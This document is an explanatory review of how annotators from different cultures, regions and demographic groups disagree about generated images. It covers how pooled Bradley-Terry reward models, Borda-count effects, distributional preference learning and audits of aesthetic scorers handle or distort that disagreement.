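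The other two sources of disagreement remain even when everyone is careful and understands the question. A stable individual difference comes from a person's own taste, knowledge or values, and that person would make the same choice next week. A stable group difference exists when most members of one group consistently prefer one image and most members of another group consistently prefer the other.

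Small groups make it hard to tell disagreement within a cultural group from disagreement between groups. Kiden and colleagues had three evaluators in their Nigerian group. The two men gave one set of depictions fairly high ratings and did not find them demeaning. The only woman, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, found the same depictions demeaning and unsatisfactory. Her gender, her residence or her personal view could each explain the difference, and three people are too few to tell which.

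### What repeated labels can separate

The table below uses invented data for four pairs of images, each with an image X and an image Y. Four people from group G and four from group H answer "Which image is better?" for each pair, then answer it again a week later. Finally, they answer a more specific question, such as "Which image shows the ceremony more accurately?" Each letter is one person's choice, with the people always in the same order and group G before the slash.

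| Source of disagreement | First labels | A week later | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | XXXY / XXXX | XXXX / XXXX | XXXX / XXXX |
| Unclear instructions | XYXY / YXXY | XYXY / YXXY | XXXX / XXXX |
| Stable individual differences | XYXY / YXXY | XYXY / YXXY | XYXY / YXXY |
| Stable group difference | XXXX / YYYY | XXXX / YYYY | XXXX / YYYY |

Disagreement caused by a slip disappears when the same person answers again. Disagreement caused by unclear instructions remains when the question is repeated but disappears when the question is made more specific. Disagreement caused by individual or group differences remains in both cases. Individual differences divide people within each group, while group differences divide the groups from each other. Real data would be messier because several sources of disagreement can affect the same pair.

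A simple model shows what each kind of repetition adds. Let *d* be how strongly person *i* in group *g* leans towards image X on occasion *t*:

$$d_{git} = \mu + a_g + b_{gi} + e_{git}$$

Here μ is the preference everyone shares, *a_g* is the group's departure from it, *b_gi* is the person's departure from their group, and *e_git* is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, including mistakes. A label shows only whether the sum is positive or negative. Separating *b* from *e* requires repeated labels from the same person, and separating *a* from *b* requires several people per group. Measuring the effect of the instructions requires a second wording of them.

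One label per pair cannot reveal disagreement, because there is no second label to compare it with. One label from each group helps only a little, because an X from group G and a Y from group H could result from any of the four causes. If a researcher drew one person at random from each group, their labels would differ in a quarter of draws for the slip, half of draws for unclear instructions or individual differences, and every draw for the group difference.

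Asking more people per group quickly reduces the chance of mistaking individual disagreement for a group difference. Suppose the members of each group are evenly split over a pair, so the groups don't differ. Two people, one from each group, would still disagree half the time, but four people from each would split perfectly along group lines in fewer than 1% of such pairs. Nayak and colleagues found modest agreement within countries, so people from one country disagree often enough for this to matter.

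### Three world regions judging the same images

The largest cross-group image study discussed here, *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024), has exactly one label per group for each item. Its more than 65,000 annotations came from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, who rated images of bags, cars, cooking pots, dogs, plates of food and storefronts. Some images were real photographs taken by people in many regions for the GeoDE collection, and others came from two image generators designed in 2021 and 2022. Current generators may produce fewer of the crude stereotypes that the raters saw.

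In one task, raters saw a reference image and two others. They chose which of the two had an object more similar to the one in the reference, and which was more appealing. The second answer is an ordinary preference label. Hall and colleagues built 15,300 of these sets. In the other task, raters saw a single image, drawn from 6,600, and selected every region where similar objects, and similar backgrounds, could be found. One person from each region labelled each item.

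Raters were more likely than outsiders to call a real photograph of their own region representative. Local raters accepted ordinary pictures with few local features, such as bags without regional patterns. Results for generated images were more mixed, but outsiders often accepted stereotypes that local raters rejected. These included simple cooking pots for Southeast Asia, plates of saucy pasta for Europe, and rural scenes with rudimentary infrastructure for Africa. In a follow-up survey with 23 responses, a rater in Southeast Asia described looking for European places that were "classy or elegant". A reward model trained mainly on outsiders' judgements of realism could therefore learn to favour stereotyped images.

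Raters also agreed less about which image was more appealing than about which object was more similar. Agreement on appeal was lower when both images were high quality, and lowest for images of Europe. Hall and colleagues suggest that perceptions of appeal vary more across regions. But three people from the same town would probably also agree less about beauty than about similarity. With one rater per region, this comparison can't show how much of the disagreement is regional, and Hall and colleagues call for several raters per region.

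The differences in average judgements of realism are better supported because they draw on thousands of items, but they come from just the 60 people left after quality checks (20 in Africa, 17 in Europe and 23 in Southeast Asia). Some completed fewer than ten tasks and others hundreds, so a few prolific raters could influence a region's average. All spoke fluent English. The results also describe world regions rather than nations, with Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa representing Africa, and Great Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain representing Europe.

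A quality check meant to catch mistakes can also remove local knowledge. For each object and region, Hall and colleagues discarded the work of raters who recognised the object in fewer than 90% of real photographs, which removed about 13% of the annotations in the comparison task. Yet local raters sometimes disagreed about whether real photographs from their own region showed a cooking pot. They also said that some generated images did not show a storefront in Southeast Asia or a cooking pot in Africa, although outsiders said they did. A rater with a stricter local idea of a cooking pot could therefore fail the check without making a mistake.

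*Jury Duty* (2026) reports that US and Chinese raters agreed on what images depicted, but their evaluations of those images had a correlation of −0.12.

### Ethnicity, age and gender within two countries

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, studied groups within countries. Their dataset, DIVE, contains ratings of how harmful generated images are. The main analysis covers 637 raters in 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories. All of them lived in the United States or the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, so a South Asian rater's score is not evidence of how people in India or Pakistan would judge the image. The ethnic categories are also broad, with "SouthAsian" including Southeast Asian raters and "EastAsian" including Middle Eastern ones.

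The 1,000 prompt-image pairs come from an earlier project in which people tried to make image generators produce harmful pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Six people had judged each image in that project, and Rastogi and colleagues gave priority to images on which those people had disagreed. Overall chance-corrected agreement among the new raters was 0.24. Agreement would probably be higher for everyday images, because this set was chosen for controversy.

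Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful they found it and how harmful they thought other people would find it. Each image received about 32 ratings, or about six per ethnic category but only about one for each of the 30 combined groups. The dataset can therefore support comparisons between broad groups on a single image, but comparing the narrowest groups requires averaging over many images.

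Black raters rated harm to themselves at 1.20 on average, and White raters at 0.77. After controls for topic and other demographics, the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The same probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and only 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The gap between Black and White raters' averages fell from 0.43 to 0.20 when the question was about harm to others. The same people rated the same images for both questions, so the size of a group difference depends partly on the question.

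To test whether groups share a perspective, Rastogi and colleagues divide the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{GAI} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and others}}$$

The index divides agreement within a group by agreement with outsiders, so a value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. It was 1.12 for Black raters, 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. Only these results remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The values for East Asian and Latinx raters were 0.98 and 0.99, which means that members of each group agreed about harm with each other roughly as much as with outsiders. Broad demographic categories can therefore hide a cohesive group or combine people who do not judge harm alike.

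Safety evaluations often rely on three to five raters, so Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that one side would usually rate unsafe and the other safe. The Black, South Asian and Latinx groups each flagged for bias between 24 and 28 images that the remaining raters considered safe, about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the category. Averaging over all raters would make these images look safe, even though a specific group consistently objects to them.

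The group differences in DIVE show that demographic background can affect how people judge images. They do not measure how often preference labels would conflict, because DIVE contains no pairwise preferences and a person can find two images equally harmful but still prefer one.

### Two minority labels

Researchers disagree about what to do with labels that go against the majority. Two examples help compare their proposals. In each, three people judge a pair of images and split two to one.

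One pair of images has the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water". One image is better drawn and fits the prompt better, but one rater selects the other by mistake. The prompt comes from *Pick-a-Pic*, where a user preferred what seems to be the worse image. The other pair shows a Hindu wedding. Two raters choose the sharper image, which lacks the sacred fire, and a third, who knows the ceremony, chooses the image with the fire.

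The Titanic label is a mistake and the wedding label reflects local knowledge, but both datasets record a two-to-one vote between the images. If only the dissenting rater had labelled each pair, each dataset would contain a single label that conflicts with what most people would choose.

### Down-weighting minority labels

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, treat minority labels as a hazard in training image generators. They attribute these labels to error, as in the Titanic pair, and to what they call valid but niche preferences, including personal taste and cultural differences. To illustrate the second cause, they asked 25 people about another pair, and 18 chose one image while seven chose the other. A dataset with one label for that pair would have a 28% chance of recording the minority choice.

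Their method, Adaptive-DPO, gives less weight to labels that look like minority choices. It does not consult more annotators. Instead, it uses *M* versions of the generator during training, consisting of the current model and running averages of its earlier states. For each version it computes ℓ, which measures how much more the model has come to favour the labelled winner over the loser than the original model did. Two quantities follow:

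$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\ell_m - \bar{\ell})^2$$

Zhang and colleagues call *c* "intra-annotator confidence" and *s* "inter-annotator stability", though neither uses information about annotators. A high *c* means that the model versions disagree with the label, and a high *s* means that their assessments vary. The constant ρ adjusts the scale. The product *u* = *s* × *c* then determines the weight of the pair in the loss:

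$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

If *c* is 0.9, *s* is 0.2 and *k₁* is 10 (the value used for the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5), then *u* is 0.18 and the pair gets a weight of 0.36. The loss also requires a wider gap between winner and loser on pairs with a low *u*, but removing this requirement changed the results very little.

Because *u* is a product, one high factor is not enough to make it high. If *c* remains at 0.9 and *s* falls to 0.01, the weight rises to 0.92. So the method can leave a label almost unchanged when every version of the model consistently predicts against it.

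The method was tested by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on *Pick-a-Pic* with a random share of the labels reversed. The table gives the average score from ImageReward, the reward model by Xu and colleagues. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored −0.15 before any preference training.

| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
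| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

With a fifth of the labels reversed, ordinary DPO lost about half of its gain from training, while Adaptive-DPO lost much less. On the original labels, the larger generator Stable Diffusion XL improved less, from 0.87 to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing each label with a majority vote among the human label and four automatic scorers. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, this reached 0.32, better than ordinary DPO but below their method.

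These results are good evidence that the method resists random errors, but weak evidence about cultural minorities. People who know a ceremony would differ from the majority in the same direction each time, unlike random reversals, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels are distributed differently. The main results also come entirely from automatic scorers, three of which were trained on pooled human choices, and a generator that stopped drawing sacred fires could still score higher on all of them.

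Adaptive-DPO is likely to handle the Titanic pair correctly. The model learns from thousands of other pairs that people prefer images that are well drawn and fit the prompt, so its prediction conflicts with the mistaken label, and the method may reduce that label's weight. The same process works against the rater who is right about the wedding pair, because the model has learned that sharper images usually win, and few choices in its training data depend on a fire. The formula cannot distinguish this rater's choice from an accidental one.

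There is still a case for following the majority when a developer must build one generator for everyone and knows nothing about the users, because doing so will please more of them. That case is weaker when the prompt names a culture, because the people best able to judge the image may be a minority of the raters.

### Several acceptable answers

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, object to choosing a single winner. Their study covers only text and one country, Malaysia. They give the example of a question about when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 to the formation of Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Both can be acceptable, but a single-winner target keeps only one.

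Chua and colleagues asked twenty participants from Malay, Chinese, Indian and several indigenous backgrounds to judge answers to 107 prompts based on Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three answers and three raters, who marked every answer as acceptable or not and explained why. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were each accepted by a majority of raters. When the researchers kept only the most accepted answer to each prompt, the answer in one of the three positions was kept for only 14 prompts, although a majority had accepted it for 73.

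Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw. If each had accepted answers independently at that rate, regardless of content, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the observed 79%. The 79% is therefore evidence that raters were willing to accept several answers, but not that their choices followed different cultural perspectives. The written explanations are better evidence of that. For example, one participant group preferred practical advice about a village proverb, but two of its three members also accepted an answer that interpreted the proverb as a gentle cultural invitation.

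Another weakness of the winner counts is that 44 of the 107 prompts had a tie for first place, so one answer's apparent dominance depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. A reward model keeps scores for the runners-up, so it loses less information than a rule that deletes them, but it has no threshold that separates acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones.

Asking raters whether each image is acceptable, instead of forcing a choice, can reverse the result for the wedding pair. The two raters who don't know the ceremony might accept both images, while the third accepts only the one with the fire. The image with the fire then has three approvals and the other has two. In the Titanic pair, only one of the three raters gives a mistaken approval, so a majority rule would discard it.

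However, the majority rule protects local knowledge only if outsiders are tolerant. If they reject the image with the fire because it is dark, only one of three raters approves it, and it is discarded like the slip. The rule also accepts the image without the fire, because the other raters outvote the one informed objection. Chua and colleagues define a valid answer as one that is acceptable from a legitimate perspective, even if few people hold that perspective, but they measure validity by majority support. They also assigned raters to prompts at random, so people from outside a region may have judged questions about it.

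### Labels without a stable preference

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. The paper draws on survey research going back to the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. The paper's own evidence comes from text.

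One classification has four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but must choose something. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and it may change with the wording. A measurement artefact comes from a failure in the task, such as careless reading. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings. The earlier table leaves out one possibility that this classification includes, which is that a person can follow clear instructions carefully and still have no preference to report.

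In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases where the same person had rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges. In 136 (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

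PluriHarms compared people's harmfulness ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic variables explained almost none of the inconsistency, so excluding a particular group would not solve the problem.

Consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results towards permissiveness. Part of that link may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters in this way produces a better reward model.

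Ghafouri and colleagues argue that adding a reliability parameter for each rater to a Bradley-Terry model would not be enough to handle these inconsistencies, because the four kinds of response need different treatment. A developer should discard a non-attitude but rewrite the question when its wording causes the problem. A single reliability parameter also cannot represent a person who answers at random about greetings but has firm views about religion.

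Repeating the question handles both example pairs better than the other two approaches. The rater who pressed the wrong button on the Titanic pair will probably choose the better image the second time, and the rater who knows the Hindu ceremony will probably choose the image with the fire again. Repeating the question may also show that the majority is unreliable. The two other raters might give different answers on different days about which image shows a Hindu wedding more accurately, because they don't know what to look for.

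Annotators can answer consistently without knowing the culture they are judging. An outsider who believes that African homes are always rudimentary will choose the stereotyped image every time and pass a consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that repeating questions also cannot detect groups that consistently interpret a word differently. If one group takes "better" to mean more accurate and another takes it to mean more attractive, each will give stable answers and the two will appear to disagree. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews or statistical tests of whether a question works the same way in each group.

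Researchers can label a response a non-attitude, meaning it reflects no real preference, when the content offers no plausible basis for one. This judgement is safe for a text such as "Hello" but riskier for images. A researcher who does not know the culture may see no basis for preferring one fold of a garment to another, and so dismiss a real preference that the rater happened to report inconsistently.

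Repeat labels are expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues point out that even a small subset is informative. Repeating 1% of the 959,000 pairs that Zhang and colleagues used would take about 9,600 additional labels. This would be enough to estimate how often raters contradict themselves, but it would not identify the slips among the other 99%. A short written reason may be more useful than a second vote for finding those, because a reason such as "there is no sacred fire" shows that the rater did not choose by accident.

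## What a single reward model learns from groups that disagree

Most developers pool all their labels and train one reward model whose input doesn't include who made each choice. The model must give each image a single score even if the groups behind the labels disagree, and the Bradley-Terry loss determines that score.

### Two groups and one score gap

Suppose image A shows a Hindu wedding without the sacred fire but is sharper, and image B includes the fire. People who do not know the ceremony supply 70% of the labels and choose A with a probability of 0.8. People who know it supply the other 30% and choose A with a probability of 0.2. The share of all labels that favour A is

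$$P = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

If *d* is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss over the pooled labels is

$$L(d) = -0.62 \log \sigma(d) - 0.38 \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

The derivative of this loss is σ(*d*) − 0.62, so the loss is lowest where σ(*d*) equals 0.62. The gap *d* is then log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.49.

Separate models for the two groups would learn gaps of about +1.39 and −1.39. The pooled gap of about 0.49 understates the majority's preference and has the wrong sign for the minority. It also differs from the gaps' weighted average of about 0.55, because pooling averages the probabilities before the loss turns them into scores. More labels in the same proportions would only bring the estimate closer to 0.49.

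The pooled model predicts 62% of all labels correctly, with 80% accuracy for the majority and 20% for the minority. A model given each annotator's group could reach 80% for both.

The 70% in this example is a share of labels, so it depends on whom the developer recruited and how many labels each person gave. How consistently each group chooses also matters. If the majority chose A with a probability of only 0.6, the share of labels for A would fall to 0.48. The pooled model would then score B slightly higher than A, even though most annotators lean towards A.

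A pooled gap does not show whether groups exist. A population in which everyone chooses A 62% of the time produces the same gap of 0.49 as the two opposed groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review of preference learning for text models, cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three outputs.

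Tuning can turn a modest reward gap into a large difference in what the generator produces. In the ideal solution to the tuning objective given earlier, tuning multiplies the generator's odds of producing A instead of B by exp(*d*/β). With β at 0.1 and a gap of 0.49, that factor is about 134. A generator that originally drew both kinds of image equally often would then draw the wedding without a fire more than 99% of the time, although only 62% of the labels favoured it. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution but shifts the generator in the same direction.

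### Three images and the Borda count

With three images, pooling can even overrule the majority. Add an image C, which includes the fire but is dark and blurred, and suppose B is slightly less sharp than A. Now 60% of annotators judge by sharpness and rank the images A, B, C. The other 40% care most about the fire and rank them B, C, A. If annotators always follow their rankings and compare every pair equally often, the results are as follows:

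| Image | Share won against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.4 |

Image A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest total because everyone prefers it to C. The pooled model puts B first. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for each image *a* shows why:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c)$$

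Here *p(a,c)* is the share of labels that prefer *a* to *c*. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for the image, and the right side is the number the image actually had. An image with more wins therefore needs a higher score. Solving the equations gives B a score about 0.31 above A's, and C a score about 1.24 below A's. The model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

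The single reward model ranks the images B, A, C, which predicts about 67% of the labels correctly, but ranking them A, B, C would predict 73%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result in general. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's culture. Their theorem says that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An output's Borda count is its average share of wins against the alternatives:

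$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

where 𝒜 is the set of outputs and an output counts as winning half the time against itself.

In the wedding example, the Borda count arguably gives a good result, because B includes the fire and nobody ranks B last. But if annotators had compared only A and B, without C, A would have won.

The result also depends on how often each kind of image appears. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, defines the Borda count relative to the distribution from which developers draw the outputs for comparison. Among the wedding images, B comes first only if images like C make up more than a fifth of the candidates. A better generator that rarely produces dark, blurred images could therefore move A into first place without any change in the annotators' preferences.

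The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give any output any score. Image datasets often have only a few outputs per prompt, and with two, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote. A real network carries what it learns from one prompt to another, so preferences for sharpness in thousands of other pictures could affect its score for a wedding picture. The theorem therefore shows how pooling can go wrong, but it can't be used to predict a particular model's scores.

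### Strength of feeling and strategic answers

A choice between two images shows which one a person prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with two populations choosing between an output and an alternative worth 0 points. In the first population, the output is worth 3 points to half the people and −1 to the other half. In the second, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Half the people choose the output in both populations, so the labels are identical, but its average value is +1 in the first and −1 in the second. No method can recover the average value from these choices alone.

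They also show that the Borda count equals the average percentile at which people rank an output among the alternatives. A viewer may rank an image last because it is dull or because it insults her religion, and either ranking has the same effect on the image's score. This reduces the influence of extreme views, which can protect against a small group with extreme demands but can also neglect people for whom an error is serious.

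Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, leaving A first with 1.2. Hired annotators probably have little reason to do this, but an organised group of volunteers might.

Developers could choose a different rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this choice can wait until after training if the model predicts the share of people who prefer each output in a pair. Ranking images by how many pairwise majority votes they win would put A first. Other objectives give weight to the worst-served group, but they require group labels or estimates of group membership.

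### Learning a distribution of scores

The remedy proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, distributional preference learning, gives each output a range of possible scores. The mean-and-variance version predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If annotators prefer *a* to *b*, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a random score for *a* exceeds one for *b*. The other version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. The spread is meant to represent disagreement caused by hidden context, so it should remain even with unlimited data.

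A summary statistic, *r²*, measures how much of the variation in scores comes from the outputs themselves:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

A low value suggests that something missing from the input strongly affects the labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where it correctly gave a wide spread to the outputs whose value depended on a hidden variable. They then tested it on chatbot replies, but not on images. Half the labels recorded which reply was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the models received no information about which question each label answered. For the mean-and-variance version, *r²* was 0.89 on helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 on harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 on both combined. The lower value on the combined labels shows that the method detected the conflict between them.

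They then gave the models 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply. A risk-averse version ranked replies by the bottom 1% of their predicted score range instead of the mean.

| Model trained on the combined labels | Scored harmful reply higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
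| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that learned a distribution did worse than the ordinary model when they ranked replies by average score. The improvement came from avoiding replies that might score very badly, which lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points.

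A risk-averse rule would probably choose B from the three wedding images, since it is the only one that neither group ranks last. But the rule would also penalise an accurate image that outsiders strongly dislike. The distribution shows that people disagree about an image, but not who objects or whether they know the ceremony.

A bell curve also describes two opposed groups poorly. If one group values an image highly and another rejects it, the curve may peak at a middling score that neither group would give. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes a more flexible method, again for text. Its model repeatedly refines random noise into a score, much as a diffusion model produces an image. Repeating the process gives a sample of scores that can form two or more clusters. When checked against repeated human annotations, the samples showed more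 separate peaks as human disagreement increased. However, the method does not identify which cultural group a cluster represents, if it represents one at all.

### When pooling does no harm

Pooling does no harm when the input shows whose judgement applies, as when a prompt names a culture and only members of that culture judge the images. *CulturalFrames* is built this way, so a single model trained on its Polish and Iranian pairs could learn how Polish raters judge images of pierogi and how Iranian raters judge images of a family at prayer, without compromising between the two groups.

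An unplanned result from Siththaranjan and colleagues supports this reasoning, though again only for text. They first used the original labels of their chatbot dataset, in which most prompts labelled for helpfulness were harmless and most prompts labelled for harmlessness tried to provoke harmful behaviour. The pooled models distinguished the two kinds of prompt and scored responses to each by the right standard. To create a conflict, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, using GPT-3.5.

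Both conditions matter. A prompt for "a wedding" doesn't specify whose customs apply, so a pooled model can only learn a compromise. A prompt for a Hindu wedding identifies the culture, but if outsiders supply most of the labels, the model learns what outsiders like in pictures of Hindu weddings. The published table of HPS v2 annotators omits their countries, so nobody can check this condition for that dataset. Even when both conditions hold, the model averages over disagreement within the culture.

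Pooling is also safe for some kinds of noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. Random labeling mistakes roughly fit this description, but cultural disagreement does not, because it concentrates on particular images, such as those that show or omit a fire.

### An audit of an aesthetic scorer

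Audits complement these derivations of what pooling can do by examining what existing scorers reward. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a small network that uses CLIP's representation of an image to predict how highly people would rate it from 1 to 10. Developers used it to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use it to evaluate generated images. The predictor was trained on average ratings instead of pairs, so the Borda result does not apply, but like a pooled reward model, it reduces many people's opinions to one score.

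Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images of objects in New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. These included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. The table shows selected departments, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored at least 6 |
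|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 21.1% |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 8.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 4.1% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 0.03% |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0.1% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0.02% |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western art above art from most of the world, but the table only partly supports this. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as the department for Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median of all. Much of the difference could arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge as a partial explanation. Comparing paintings from different cultures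 would be a better test of cultural bias.

Realistic works scored clearly higher among the 81,444 artworks from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern Western art. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted French city scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso. So Western art can also score badly if it is abstract or distorted.

The origin of the ratings makes a cultural bias plausible. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography competition site and had an average of 210 ratings each. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts. These images had a median of one rating each, and the 50 most active people supplied 87% of these ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest. No survey recorded the raters' backgrounds, so Taylor and colleagues infer from the sites' language and users that most raters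 were Western.

The competition data's creators published the full distribution of votes for each photograph and found that photographs that divided voters tended to be unconventional. The predictor's developer trained it on each photograph's average vote, which removed the information about disagreement.

### Demographic bias under optimization

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited reward models trained on human preferences, including PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, along with other scorers such as CLIP. To test the effect of optimizing images for a high score, they kept the generator fixed and adjusted the random noise from which it produces an image, taking 100 small steps towards a higher reward. If the score were an unbiased measure of quality, these steps would improve the picture without changing the person's race or making them more sexualized.

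In one experiment, the prompts asked for full-body photos of men or women, some doing everyday things such as eating pizza. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that an automatic classifier marked as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

Another experiment used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor". The researchers first searched for noise that made the generator draw a person of a chosen race and gender, then optimized the image for a reward. Of the people initially classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People initially classified as White were nearly always still classified as White afterward.

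The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers used CLIP, which has its own biases, to classify each person by comparing the image with portraits of people who had reported their own race. The starting images also came from a long search, so they may have been unusually easy to push back towards the generator's default. However, when the researchers sought low rewards instead, the non-White classifications were better preserved, which suggests that the reward itself caused much of the shift.

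Scores for existing images show a similar pattern. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared sets of similar images that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the text described the person as "dishonest". For occupations, the models tended to favour the gender that holds most of those jobs in the United States. The images also differed in details such as earrings and backgrounds, but the pattern recurred across several datasets.

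This is strong evidence of demographic bias, meaning that a scorer treats images differently according to the race or gender of the person shown. The study does not provide evidence of the cultural bias at issue in the wedding pair, which would favour one group's customs or standards over another's, because it did not test cultural practices or compare annotators from different cultures. A Black doctor in a generated photograph could be Nigerian, Brazilian or American. Demographic bias could still distort images of a culture, for example if tuning lightened the faces in a picture of a Nigerian wedding.

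The museum audit comes closer to measuring cultural bias, but it doesn't separate culture from medium. *CuRe* cites earlier work that found an American and European bias in CLIP, and notes that scorers of this type depend on enough training examples linking an artefact to its region. PickScore, HPS v2 and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor all build on CLIP, so some of their cultural gaps may predate any human ratings. If so, adding annotators from more countries would only partly fix the gaps. Neither audit separates the encoder's influence from the annotators'. Doing so would require training the same network on different groups' judgements of the same images.

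### The case for shared standards of beauty

In *Representing Beauty*, Rusnak (2025) disputes the idea that neural networks' representations of beauty merely reflect Western training data. He argues that beauty has an objective basis in the physical world, which people perceive and develop through culture. If so, models trained on different data should represent beautiful images in similar ways.

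To test this, Rusnak took photographs from the same competition dataset that helped train the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and divided them by their human ratings. He checked whether different networks placed the same images close together. Agreement with a reference network, DINOv2, was higher for high-rated photographs than for low-rated ones. This held for ChineseCLIP, whose training data came almost entirely from China, and for VICReg, which learned from images without captions or human ratings.

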